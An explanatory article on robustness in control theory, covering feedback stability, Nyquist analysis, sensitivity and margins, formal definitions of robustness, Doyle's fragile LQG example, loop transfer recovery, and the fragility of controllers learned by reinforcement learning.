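# Robustness in control theory: stability across a family of plants and guarantees over distributions of environments

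## Feedback loops, models and stability

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer a physical system by adjusting its inputs while it runs. Engineers design a controller using a mathematical model, which never matches the real system exactly. Robustness is, roughly, the controller's ability to keep working despite this mismatch. A precise definition requires some additional concepts, nearly all of which concern what happens to a signal as it travels around a feedback loop.

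A car's cruise control is an example of a feedback loop. The car is the *plant*, the physical system under control, with the throttle setting as its input and the speed as its output. A sensor measures the speed, and the *controller* is a rule that turns the gap between desired and measured speed into a throttle setting. The throttle changes the speed, and the measured speed in turn changes the throttle. This loop is called *feedback*. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, simulated a car under such a controller going from 25 to 30 metres per second, with masses between 1,000 and 3,000 kg. Every version reached the new speed within about five seconds despite the differences in mass.

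With a model of the car, an engineer could calculate in advance which throttle setting produces 30 metres per second and apply it without using a sensor. But the car would not hold that speed on a hill or when towing a trailer. Skogestad and Postlethwaite, in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, give these as the basic reasons for feedback: nobody knows the disturbances exactly, and no model of the plant is exact. They add that only feedback can stabilize a plant that is unstable by itself.

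Feedback can also make a stable plant unstable. A familiar example is the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives another example, a stable plant whose output at first moves the wrong way after a change of input. The controller multiplies the error by a constant, the *gain*. For gains below 2.5 the output settles. At 2.5 it oscillates indefinitely with a period of 15.2 seconds, and at 3 the oscillations grow. The instability comes entirely from the controller reacting too strongly to a response that arrives late and initially has the wrong sign.

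### Poles

Take a plant simple enough to do by hand, say a small motor with voltage u and shaft speed y, obeying

dy/dt = −2y + 5u.

This equation is linear, and its coefficients do not change with time. For systems of this kind an exponential input e^(st) produces an output of the same shape, G(s)e^(st), once any start-up transient has died away. Substituting both into the equation gives sG = −2G + 5, so

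G(s) = 5/(s + 2).

G is the *transfer function* of the plant. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a set of workshop slides, uses the same G as its example. The denominator is zero at s = −2, so −2 is a *pole*. With no input, the motor's speed decays as e^(−2t).

A pole at p adds a term in e^(pt) to the response. The term decays if the real part of p is negative and grows if it is positive. A linear system is therefore *stable* when all its poles have negative real parts, which places them in the left half of the complex plane. Poles on the imaginary axis give oscillations that never decay, and count as unstable. In practice, stability means that bounded disturbances cause only bounded errors.

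Closing the loop with a constant gain k gives u = k(r − y), where r is the desired speed. The equation becomes dy/dt = −(2 + 5k)y + 5kr, with its pole at −(2 + 5k). For k = 2 the pole is at −12, and errors decay six times faster than without control. Connecting the sensor backwards is equivalent to making k negative, and the loop becomes unstable when k falls below −0.4.

For any linear plant G and controller K, the same algebra gives y = GK/(1 + GK) · r. The closed-loop poles are the solutions of 1 + GK = 0, provided no unstable pole of the plant or controller cancels out of the product GK. This product, L = GK, is the *loop transfer function*.

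### The point −1

Solving for the poles shows whether a loop is stable, but as Åström and Murray point out, it gives little guidance on how to change the controller if the loop is unstable. The alternative is to examine how the system responds to sine waves. A stable linear system that receives a sine wave of frequency ω eventually puts out a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a shift in time. The *frequency response* G(jω), where j is the square root of −1, is a complex number that describes both changes. Its magnitude is the gain and its angle is the phase. At ω = 2 radians per second the motor has G = 5/(2 + 2j), so the output wave is 1.77 times as large as the input and lags it by 45 degrees.

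Suppose someone cuts the loop at the controller's input and injects a sine wave of frequency ω there. The controller and plant multiply the wave by L(jω), and the subtraction in "desired minus measured" flips its sign, so the wave comes back multiplied by −L(jω). If L(jω) = −1, the returning wave is identical to the injected one, and it would keep circulating if someone removed the signal generator and joined the cut ends. NASA builds such a loop from the plant 4/(s² + 2.0407s + 4) and the controller 20/(s + 5). L equals −1 at 3.7687 radians per second, and two closed-loop poles lie at ±3.7687j, on the boundary of stability.

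The *Nyquist criterion* extends this boundary case to a full test of stability. It uses the curve that L(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω runs from −∞ to ∞. The closed loop is stable exactly when this curve encircles −1 counterclockwise as many times as L has poles in the right half-plane. If L has no such poles, the curve must not encircle −1. A single pole on the imaginary axis is allowed if the path along the axis makes a small detour around it. The test works because the closed-loop poles are the zeros of 1 + L, and a theorem of complex analysis says that the number of times 1 + L winds around zero determines how many more zeros than poles it has in the right half-plane.

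For the motor with k = 2, L = 10/(s + 2), and the Nyquist curve is a circle through 0 and 5 on the real axis. The curve never enters the left half of the plane, so it cannot encircle −1.

A feedback loop can be stable even if a sine wave comes back larger than it left and in step with the original. Åström and Murray give the example L = 3(s + 6)²/(s(s + 1)²). A sine wave at 2 radians per second returns in step and twelve times as large, yet the closed loop is stable because the Nyquist curve crosses the negative real axis at −12 and again at −4.5 and makes no net turn around −1. Reducing the gain to a tenth moves the crossings to −1.2 and −0.45, on either side of −1, and makes the loop unstable. Lowering the gain can also destabilize a loop with an unstable plant. An inverted pendulum with G = 1/(s² − 1) and controller k(s + 2) stays up only if k exceeds 0.5.

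### Sensitivity and the H∞ norm

Much of what a designer wants from a closed loop comes down to two transfer functions, the *sensitivity* S and the *complementary sensitivity* T:

S = 1/(1 + GK),  T = GK/(1 + GK).

Put them over their common denominator and the sum is (1 + GK)/(1 + GK), so S + T = 1 at every frequency, whatever the controller. If a disturbance d adds to the output and noise n adds to the measurement, the error is

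y − r = −S·r + S·d − T·n.

A small S therefore gives good tracking and disturbance rejection, and a small T keeps sensor noise from driving the plant. Since S and T add up to 1, no controller can make both small at the same frequency. Designers usually make S small at low frequencies, where reference signals are mostly found, and T small at high frequencies, where noise is the larger problem, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe.

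For the motor with k = 2, S = (s + 2)/(s + 12) and T = 10/(s + 12). Their magnitudes are:

| Frequency (rad/s) | Size of S | Size of T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The sizes of S and T add up to 1 only at zero frequency, because at other frequencies they are complex numbers with different angles. At zero frequency T is 0.83, so the motor settles at 83% of the requested speed. A larger k would bring it closer to that speed.

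S also measures how much an error in the model matters. A small relative change in G produces S times that relative change in T. Let the 5 in the motor's equation drop to 4, a loss of 20%. Without feedback the steady speed for a given voltage falls by 20% as well. With k = 2 it falls from 0.833 to 0.8 of the request, or 4%. (The formula predicts 3.3%, since it is exact only for infinitesimal changes.)

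The *H∞ norm* of a stable system, written ‖G‖∞, summarizes its frequency response by the largest gain |G(jω)| over all frequencies. For the motor loop, ‖T‖∞ is 0.83, reached at zero frequency, and ‖S‖∞ is 1, which S approaches as the frequency rises. When a plant has several inputs and outputs, G(jω) is a matrix, and the gain also depends on how the input is divided among the channels. The norm is then the gain for the worst division at the worst frequency, which equals the peak over frequency of the largest singular value of G(jω). The small-gain theorem, the basic test for stability under bounded model error, is stated in terms of this norm.

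### Margins

A stable loop can still be close to instability. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* includes, among the common measures of relative stability, how much some parameter can vary before the loop becomes unstable. The two classical margins are of this type. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop gain can rise before the Nyquist curve reaches −1. In simple cases it equals 1/|L| at the frequency where L has a phase of −180 degrees. The *phase margin* is the extra lag that brings the curve to −1, measured at the frequency where |L| = 1.

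Åström and Murray work through the loop transfer function L(s) = 3/(s + 1)³. At ω = √3, each of the three factors lags by 60 degrees, for a total of 180, and |L| is 3/8. The gain margin is the reciprocal, 8/3, or about 2.67, and the phase margin is 41.7 degrees. They suggest gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30 to 60 degrees as reasonable targets, and this loop falls within both ranges.

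But each margin allows for only one kind of change to the Nyquist curve, stretching or rotation, and a real plant may differ from its model in both ways at once. Åström and Murray construct a loop with a phase margin of 70 degrees and a gain margin that they compute as 266, yet its step response is a long, barely damped oscillation. The curve passes within 0.27 of the point −1 at a frequency where neither margin is measured. The shortest distance from the curve to −1 is a better single measure. The distance at each frequency is |1 + L|, which equals 1/|S|, so the shortest distance is 1/‖S‖∞. In this loop ‖S‖∞ is about 3.7, compared with roughly 2.2 for 3/(s + 1)³.

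### Where the model stops being true

By these measures, the motor with k = 2 is far from instability. Its phase margin is about 101 degrees, and its gain margin is infinite because the closed-loop pole, −(2 + 5k), is negative for every positive k. In this model, the loop would remain stable even at a gain of a million.

The infinite gain margin holds for the model 5/(s + 2) but not for the real motor, because the model leaves out, among other things, the time that the sensor and the computer take. A pure delay does not change the amplitude of a sine wave, but it adds phase lag in proportion to frequency. With k = 2, a delay of 0.18 seconds uses up the whole phase margin, and with k = 20, a delay of only 0.016 seconds is enough.

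A more careful model would not remove the difficulty either. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum state in *Feedback Control Theory* (1990) that no mathematical system can model a real one precisely, and that going from a design to the physical plant always takes a "leap of faith". They note that a real plant given the same input twice produces two different outputs. Slides from the University of Minnesota compare the measured frequency responses of a voice coil motor with the simplified model used to design its controller. The motor's actual dynamics are more complex than the model and vary from one part to the next, and the model becomes less accurate at higher frequencies.

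MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture for an undergraduate control course, makes the same point about a magnetic levitation rig. Even if one accepts the form of the rig's transfer function, there is little reason to trust the values of its three parameters. The lecture therefore writes the true plant as (1 + δ) times the nominal model, where δ is an unknown relative error. A phase margin covers errors that only rotate the response, and a gain margin covers errors that only rescale it. A designer who expects other errors has to state which plants the controller must handle and show that the loop is stable for all of them.

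## What it means for a property to be robust

Stability is not the only thing a designer may want from every plant in a family. Take the motor again, still with k = 2, but suppose that nobody knows its two coefficients exactly:

dy/dt = −ay + bu, with a between 1 and 3 and b between 4 and 6.

The closed-loop pole lies at −(a + 2b), which is negative for every allowed pair, so the loop is stable for the whole family. The motor settles at 2b/(a + 2b) of the requested speed, which ranges from 73% (a = 3, b = 4) to 92% (a = 1, b = 6). Every motor in the family therefore meets a requirement of at least 70%, but if the customer wants 80%, the weakest motors fail even though the nominal one passes with 83%. All the motors remain stable with up to 0.1 seconds of delay in the loop, but with up to 0.2 seconds some do not, including the nominal motor, which tolerates only 0.18 seconds.

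The same controller may or may not count as robust, depending on the property and on the plants that the designer admits. The definition therefore needs three parts, which are a system, a property and a set of conditions. *A property of a system is robust over a set of conditions if it holds under every condition in the set.* Here the system is the feedback loop and the conditions are the possible plants. Calling a controller "robust" is incomplete without naming the property and the set.

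In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) put square brackets around the system, the property and the set of perturbations in their definition to show that the user must specify each one. They also bracket "invariant", because someone has to decide how much the property can change and still count as invariant. In the motor example, that decision is part of the property ("at least 70%"). They add that calling a whole system robust without specifying these terms can only mean that it handles its trade-offs well.

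Electropedia, the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, gives a definition with the same structure. Its entry for *robust control* (2013) describes closed-loop control that keeps system properties "within a prescribed area" even if the plant or the controller departs from the design assumptions by up to "a predetermined amount". The properties may be stability, damping or the overshoot after a step. The departures include neglected delays, parameters that shift with operating conditions, and a controller that works less than ideally once built.

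### One controller for every plant

For a controller already in hand, robust stability means that K stabilizes every G in the family. Kwakernaak (1982), in *A condition for robust stabilizability*, defined a matching property of the family itself. A family of linear plants is *robustly stabilizable* if there is a single fixed controller that stabilizes each member. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", this reads

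∃K ∀G: K stabilizes G.

Swapping the quantifiers gives a much weaker statement,

∀G ∃K: K stabilizes G,

which requires only that each plant have some controller of its own. Consider an unstable plant whose actuator may be wired either way round, so that G is 1/(s − 1) or −1/(s − 1). With a constant gain k, the closed-loop pole is at 1 − k for the positive sign and 1 + k for the negative sign. A gain of 2 works for the positive sign and a gain of −2 for the negative sign. No gain works for both, and neither does any more elaborate linear controller with fixed coefficients.

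Kwakernaak gave a condition under which a common controller for a family of plants is sure to exist. For plants with one input and one output, it requires that all the plants have the same number of zeros (values of s at which G(s) = 0), that the zeros stay within a bounded region of the left half-plane, and that the constant multiplying G at high frequency keep the same sign. The plants may be stable or unstable. For example, the family G = b/(s − a), with a between −3 and 3 and b between 1 and 10, includes both kinds, but a gain of 4 puts the closed-loop pole at a − 4b, which is never above −1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a family that violates it may still have a common controller.

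Adaptive control aims at the weaker statement. An adaptive controller changes its own coefficients while the plant runs. For the plant with the uncertain wiring, it could start with k = 2 and switch to −2 if the error grows. With the wrong sign the pole is at 3, so the error grows 4.5-fold in half a second. If the controller switches then, the error takes another 1.5 seconds to return to its starting size. Such a controller can work with very little prior knowledge of the plant. *The order of any stabilizing regulator is sufficient a priori information for adaptive stabilization* (Mårtensson, 1985) showed that it is enough to know a number l such that some ordinary controller with l internal state variables stabilizes the plant. This is almost the statement ∀G ∃K, with a limit on how complicated K may be.

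An adaptive controller also satisfies ∃K ∀G, because it is a single rule that the designer fixes before the plant is switched on. The contrast therefore depends on what counts as a K. Kwakernaak's controllers are linear with constant coefficients. Dorato (1987), in *A historical review of robust control*, likewise confined the term to fixed controllers, excluding self-tuning ones. Even if an adaptive rule counts as a K, it also has to cope with plants that its designer did not foresee. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, studies at MIT around 1980 showed that the standard adaptive algorithms of the time had "vanishingly small robustness".

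Sometimes no controller has the desired property for every plant, or the controllers that have it perform badly. The designer may then settle for a weaker guarantee, usually one that involves a probability distribution D over plants or over *environments*. An environment includes everything outside the controller that varies between trials, such as terrain or lighting.

| Guarantee for one controller K | What it still permits |
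|---|---|
| The property holds for every G in the family | No failure within the family |
| The property holds for most G, with probability at least 1 − ε under D | Failures of any severity, with probability up to ε |
| The average cost over environments drawn from D stays below a bound | Very bad results in some environments, if the others make up for them |
| A probability or average bound holds for every D in a set of distributions | Rare or offsetting failures under each D |

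An average can hide a failure in one environment. A controller with an error of 1% in 99 environments and 100% in the hundredth has an average error of about 2%. This is lower than the average for a controller with an error of 5% everywhere, although the 5% controller never loses control. A probability bound that holds for every distribution in a set becomes a worst-case bound if the set includes, for each plant, a distribution that puts all its weight on that plant.

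### Stability, disturbance rejection and optimality

Ordinary stability concerns a loop whose plant is exactly G. Robust stability concerns what happens if the plant is something else.

Disturbance rejection also keeps the plant fixed, but varies the signals that reach it from outside. Improving rejection can shrink the family of plants for which the loop is stable. Raising the motor's gain from 2 to 20 reduces the error that remains after a steady disturbance at the output from 17% of the disturbance to 2%, but the loop then tolerates far less delay. IEEE's *Robust stability* defines the term as stability for every plant in a prescribed set, and includes external disturbances among the things the set may represent. This definition is too loose for linear loops. A disturbance doesn't move the poles, so no bounded disturbance can make a stable linear loop unstable, though a large enough one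 can sometimes destabilize a nonlinear loop.

An optimal controller minimizes a cost, traditionally for one model. If the cost is the motor's steady error, the best gain in the model is the largest available, which leaves almost no tolerance for delay. Minimizing a less crude cost does not guarantee robustness either. In 1978, Doyle gave an example of an optimal controller whose margins can be arbitrarily small. However, robustness and optimality are compatible, since a designer can also seek the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over a family. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, wrote that the distinction between the two fields had "effectively disappeared", because robust control theory had absorbed the methods of optimal control.

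### Is "robust" more than "stable"?

In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Erica Jen argued that "stable" and "robust" differ in substance. Jen described robustness as a measure of how well a feature of a system persists under perturbations that often come in combination and differ in kind from those that stability theory addresses. Understanding this persistence, Jen argued, requires studying how the system's organization interacts with its dynamics, what assumptions about the environment are built into it, how it evolved, and whether it can learn or switch between functions.

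Control engineers tend to see the difference between stability and robustness as one of degree. In *Motifs, Control, and Stability*, Doyle and Csete (2005) describe stability as the preservation of a specific behaviour over time under some set of perturbations, which already includes all three parts of the definition of robustness. They say engineers use "robustness" more broadly, to include short-term behaviour and a wider range of perturbations.

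Jen is right about the textbook notion of stability, which covers changes to a system's state but not to its equations. Robust stability covers changes to the equations, and its definition doesn't require them to be small, smooth or of a single type. If two identical amplifiers drive the motor and one fails, b drops from 5 to 2.5. The designer can add this broken plant to the family. The loop remains stable, with its pole at −7, and the speed settles at 71% of the requested speed. Alderson and Doyle extend the definition much further. They treat reliability as robustness to component failures, scalability as robustness to changes in a system's size and complexity, and evolvability as the robustness of lineages over long time scales. On this reading, Jen's perturbations are further types of change that the definition already allowed.

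This answer works for the definition but not for the theorems. The Nyquist criterion applies to linear loops and has no counterpart for a company that reorganizes or an animal that learns. Two of Jen's points also still hold. First, a system that copes with trouble by switching to another function may have no single property that persists, unless one chooses something as vague as "it survives". Second, designers leave their implicit assumptions about the environment out of the set. In the motor example, the absence of delay was such an assumption until someone thought of delay. The formal definition covers any perturbation a designer can list, but it does not help the designer decide what to list.

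### How the word entered control

Engineers pursued robustness long before they used the word. Doyle remarks that robustness "has always been the point of feedback". In *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, Khammash (2016) describes the telephone amplifiers of the 1920s, whose vacuum tubes drifted so much that somebody had to adjust them every hour. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs solved the problem by feeding part of the output back into the input with its sign reversed. In the Soviet Union, Lur'e and Postnikov published a paper in 1944 on stability for a whole class of nonlinear systems at once. Fradkov and Polyak, in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, count this line of work as the first approach to robust stability.

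Control theorists began using the word "robust" in the 1970s, when problems emerged with LQG, the dominant theory of optimal control. LQG computes a controller from a linear plant model and a statistical model of the noise. Safonov and Fan report that in one simulation an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. They credit E. J. Davison with introducing "robust" to control theory in 1976, and Safonov and Michael Athans with first using "robustness" for stability margins in the same year. Dorato dates the term "robust control" to 1972.

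Early uses of "robust" differed in which property had to persist. Davison required the error caused by certain disturbances to still disappear gradually under plant changes that leave the loop stable. Safonov and Athans required the loop to remain stable when gain or phase changed in several control channels at once.

### Families that are too small or too large

If the family contains only the nominal plant, every controller that stabilizes this plant provides robust stability, and the word "robust" adds nothing. A slightly larger family changes little, because small changes in a and b move the motor's closed-loop pole only slightly, and the same is true of the poles and coefficients of other loops. Every stable loop is therefore robustly stable over some small enough family.

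It is better to report how far the family can grow before stability fails than to set a minimum size, which would be arbitrary. If the motor's nominal model is wrong by a constant relative error δ, the plant is (1 + δ) · 5/(s + 2), and with k = 2 the closed-loop pole is at −(12 + 10δ). The loop stays stable until δ falls to −1.2, where the motor's response has the opposite sign and a fifth of its nominal strength. Robustness is then a margin rather than a yes-or-no property, and the designer can compare that margin with the errors that are likely in practice.

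A family can also be so large that almost no system is stable across all of it. Doyle and Csete discuss "structural stability", a notion from a study of gene-regulation networks that requires a system to be stable whatever the signs and magnitudes of its interactions. They think few systems would meet this requirement, and point out that complete control systems never do, because feedback depends on having the right signs. For example, the motor loop's pole is at −(a + bk), so of the eight possible sign combinations for the three constants, only the two with a positive and b and k of the same sign guarantee stability for all magnitudes in this model. Doyle and Csete add that in both technology and biology it is much easier to make components with reliable signs than with precise values, which is a reason to choose a family with fixed signs and wide ranges of magnitudes.

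### Robust to one change, fragile to another

A loop can be almost immune to one kind of change and very sensitive to another. Khammash's main example is a modern version of Black's amplifier. An amplifier with a very large gain A sits in a loop that feeds back a fraction β of the output, where two resistors set β = R₁/(R₁ + R₂). The overall gain is

A/(1 + Aβ) ≈ 1/β = 1 + R₂/R₁.

The overall gain barely depends on A. If R₂ is ten times R₁, the overall gain is about 11. Reducing A from 100,000 to 50,000 changes it by about 0.01%, whereas increasing R₂ by 10% raises it from 11 to 12. Khammash finds that, with typical component values, the output's relative sensitivity is close to zero for the amplifier's internal parameters and about 0.91 in magnitude for each resistor.

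Under the definition, whether this circuit is robust depends on which parameter varies. Its gain is robust over a wide range of A but not over a comparable range of R₂. Khammash argues that this is a good tradeoff, because precise resistors are much easier to make than precise high-gain amplifiers. The sensitivity to R₂ is also useful, since it lets the user set the gain by choosing the resistors.

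Alderson and Doyle cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a backup flight computer in case the primary one failed. Both computers ran the same software, and the same fault crashed them within moments of each other. The backup protected the rocket against a hardware failure in one computer but not against an error common to both.

Keel and Bhattacharyya started a dispute over this kind of fragility with *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (1997). They took controllers from several standard methods of robust and optimal design and varied the coefficients of the controller instead of the plant. In their examples, vanishingly small changes made the loop unstable. Makila replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998) that the problem was well known, that it came from a poor choice of examples, and that a different optimization criterion would fix it. Moreira and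 Basilio argued in *Fragility problem revisited* that the stability margin in the original paper can be very conservative and so make a controller look more fragile than it is.

These objections concern how common and how severe the problem is. A controller could still be robust over its family of plants and fragile in its own coefficients. Electropedia's definition covers this case because it counts departures in the controller as well as in the plant. Keel and Bhattacharyya also observed that the fragility usually appears as extremely poor gain and phase margins. A loop with margins that poor is fragile to changes in the plant too, since multiplying K by 1.01 changes the product GK just as multiplying G by 1.01 does. A family that allowed for small errors in the plant's gain and phase would have ruled these controllers out.

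## An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

An optimal controller minimizes a cost function for one model of the plant. By the mid-1970s, control theorists had proved that a standard family of optimal controllers tolerates large model errors without being designed to, provided that sensors measure the plant's entire state. In Doyle's 1978 example, the controller has to estimate two state variables from one noisy measurement, and its stability margins can be arbitrarily small.

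### With every state measured

The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) controls a plant of the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x is the *state*, a list of variables such as positions and speeds whose current values, together with the future input, determine the plant's future behavior. The designer chooses weights Q and R, and the LQR minimizes the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes deviations of the state from zero and control effort. The best controller is u = −Kx, with constant gains K that a computer finds by solving a matrix equation.

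A plant with one state illustrates the tolerance. Let dx/dt = x + u, which is unstable without control, and let the cost be the integral of qx² + u². The optimal control is u = −kx, with k = 1 + √(1 + q). If the actuator delivers m times the intended input, the closed-loop pole is at 1 − mk, so the loop is stable as long as m exceeds 1/k. Since k is greater than 2 for every positive q, the loop tolerates any increase in gain and a decrease to one half.

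The same range holds for every LQR with one input. Harvey, Safonov and colleagues derived it in *Optimal Linear Control* (1979), Honeywell's final report to the US Office of Naval Research, from the inequality |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1, which holds at every frequency. The Nyquist curve of an LQR loop therefore never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1. Multiplying the loop gain by m is equivalent to moving the critical point from −1 to −1/m. For every m above one half, that point is still inside the circle, so the number of encirclements does not change. The phase margin is at least 60 degrees, because any point with |L| = 1 that lies outside the circle is at least 60 degrees away from −1. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) covers both margins with one condition. If Q and R have only positive eigenvalues, the loop stays stable under any relative error δ in the plant's frequency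 response whose real part is at least −0.5.

These margins give less protection than they seem to. In the one-state example, the loop tolerates a delay of 0.44 seconds with q = 3 but only 0.015 seconds with q = 9,999, although the second loop has wider gain and phase margins. A related weakness, which Harvey and colleagues noted, is that L falls only in proportion to 1/ω at high frequencies, which is too slow for many design specifications. Doyle wrote in 1996 that the LQR guarantees had been "of no practical value".

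The guarantee also depends on continuous time, whereas a digital controller updates its output at fixed intervals. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time LQR that tolerates a gain increase of less than 2√r, where r is the penalty on control effort, which is under 2% for r = 0.0001. According to Postlethwaite's email *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (2000), the margins of a sampled design approach the continuous-time values as the sampling rate rises.

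### Adding a filter

Sensors rarely measure the whole state. MIT's magnetic levitation rig measures two of its three state variables, and differentiating a measured signal to get the third would amplify the noise.

The *Kalman filter* instead estimates the state by running a model of the plant alongside the real one. If the measurement is y = Cx + v, where v is sensor noise, the estimate x̂ follows

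dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + H(y − Cx̂).

The first two terms are the model's prediction, and the last corrects it using the gap between the actual and predicted measurements. The gains H minimize the mean squared estimation error for the assumed noise intensities. Applying the LQR gains to the estimate, u = −Kx̂, gives the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian with the assumed intensities, no other controller that uses the same measurements has a lower average cost. The closed-loop poles are then those of the LQR loop and the filter, so the loop is stable.

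### Doyle's two-state plant

Doyle's plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v.

The transfer function from u to y is 1/(s − 1)². The disturbance w is white noise of intensity σ that enters both equations equally, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the optimal filter adds the correction d(y − x̂₁) to both of its equations, with

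f = 2 + √(4 + q),  d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Suppose now that the actuator delivers mu instead of u, while the filter's equations still contain u. The closed-loop poles are the roots of

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df].

Only the last two coefficients depend on m. The loop can be stable only if both are positive, and the constant term falls to zero at m = 1 + 1/(df).

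If q = σ = 60, then d = f = 10 and the constant term is 1 + 100(1 − m). This reaches zero at m = 1.01, so a gain error of 1% destabilizes the loop. An error of 2% puts a pole at about 0.044, so deviations double roughly every 16 seconds. If sensors measured both states, the same regulator would tolerate any m above 0.2.

Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient. The coefficient of s is 16 + 200(m − 1), which remains positive down to m = 0.92. The full Routh–Hurwitz test, which also compares products of the coefficients, raises the lower limit to 0.93, so the loop is stable for m between 0.93 and 1.01.

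Increasing q or σ moves the upper limit toward 1, and Doyle remarked that designers often made these changes hoping to improve a loop. Decreasing them barely helps, because f and d are always greater than 4. The upper limit therefore stays below 1 + 1/16, and no choice of q and σ lets this loop tolerate a gain increase of 6.25%.

### Why the guarantee fails

Leaving out the noise, the estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys

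de/dt = (A − HC)e + (m − 1)Bu.

When m = 1, the last term vanishes and the error decays regardless of the control input. Otherwise, each control action disturbs the estimate, which changes the next control action. This creates a second feedback path whose effect on the polynomial is proportional to (m − 1)df, so high gains in the regulator and the filter magnify the effect of a small gain error. If the filter's equations contained the true input mu, the second path would disappear and the full LQR gain range would return.

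The Nyquist curve shows the same loss. For d = f = 10, L is −100/101 at zero frequency, which is within 0.01 of the critical point. An LQR curve always stays at least 1 away from that point.

Doyle's example shows that LQG controllers as a class have no guaranteed margin. Doyle concluded only that designers must check the margins of each design, not that every LQG controller, or even a typical one, is fragile. Doyle also wrote that fragile examples with stable plants are easy to construct, but gave none. Lee and colleagues give one in discrete time, which becomes arbitrarily fragile as the sensor noise and the control penalty shrink together.

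### Loop transfer recovery

Within a year, Doyle and Stein (1979) described a fix in *Robustness with observers*. They adjusted the filter so that the loop transfer function approaches that of the LQR, a procedure that became known as *loop transfer recovery*. In the version that Harvey and colleagues describe, the designer adds fictitious noise to the filter's model at the point where the control input u enters the plant, then increases the noise's intensity. The resulting filter relies less on the predicted effect of u and more on the measurements, so an error in the actuator's gain distorts the estimate less.

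Full recovery requires a plant with no zeros in the right half-plane. Doyle's plant has no zeros at all, so the method applies. The table gives the margins for q = 1 under different noise assumptions in the filter design.

| Controller | Stable range of m | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 to ∞ | 62° |
| LQG, noise in both equations, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, noise in both equations, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 to 1.0000002 | 18° |
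| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° |
| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° |
| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° |

Adding fictitious noise to the filter's design helps only if the noise enters at the right place, and the filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise. Harvey and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the state estimate. In the last row of the table, one of the filter's two gains is about a million, so the controller passes on a great deal of sensor noise.

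### From the Trident study to μ

Doyle's result was taken seriously partly because LQG had already fallen short in realistic studies. The simulation in which a Trident submarine surfaced came from a classified study by Systems Control Inc. According to Safonov and Fan, its consultant was Michael Athans of MIT, a leading proponent of LQG. Athans and several colleagues also designed an LQG-based controller for the F-8C Crusader fighter. They reported "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need to modify the theoretical design using common sense. Rosenbrock and McMorran had warned in 1971 that LQG theory ignored the essential requirement of an adequate stability margin when loop gains change in any combination.

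The first results from Athans's group were encouraging. In 1975 a master's student, P. K. Wong, proved that an LQR with several inputs stays stable when the gains of all its inputs are multiplied at once by factors between one half and infinity. A year later Safonov and Athans proved the corresponding result for phase changes of up to 60 degrees. Doyle recalls that supporters of LQG cited such guarantees as evidence of inherent robustness.

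Honeywell had begun its own programme in 1974 to turn optimal control into a practical design method. Harvey and colleagues write that they initially assumed it would be enough to study plants with every state measured, and that the usual specifications for one input would extend directly to several. Both assumptions turned out to be wrong. The team knew that a compensator could make the LQR's loop gain fall faster at high frequencies by giving up some margin. Since a Kalman filter acts as a compensator, they examined its margins too and found that none were guaranteed. They also found that testing one loop at a time could miss instability that arose when several loops changed together.

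In 1978 Gunter Stein assembled a team at Honeywell that included Doyle and Safonov and began measuring robustness with singular values. More than 30 researchers attended a workshop on the new methods at MIT in April 1979. In 1981 Zames introduced H∞ design, which minimizes a worst-case gain. Doyle introduced μ, a measure for several simultaneous uncertainties, the following year.

### Learned controllers

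Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a reward. If the reward is the negative of the LQG cost, a successful algorithm approaches the LQG controller, including its margins. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a sampled version of Doyle's plant with q and σ equal to 1,000. They adjusted four controller parameters by gradient steps from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated each reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs. The best controller they found had an LQG cost about 8% above the optimum, and a gain increase of 1.1% or a phase change of a third of a degree was enough to destabilize the loop.

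Training with more process noise made the margins smaller, which is consistent with the limit 1 + 1/(df). Venkataraman and Seiler then multiplied the plant's input by a random factor during training, using ranges of up to ±40%. The margins and the cost both increased as the range grew.

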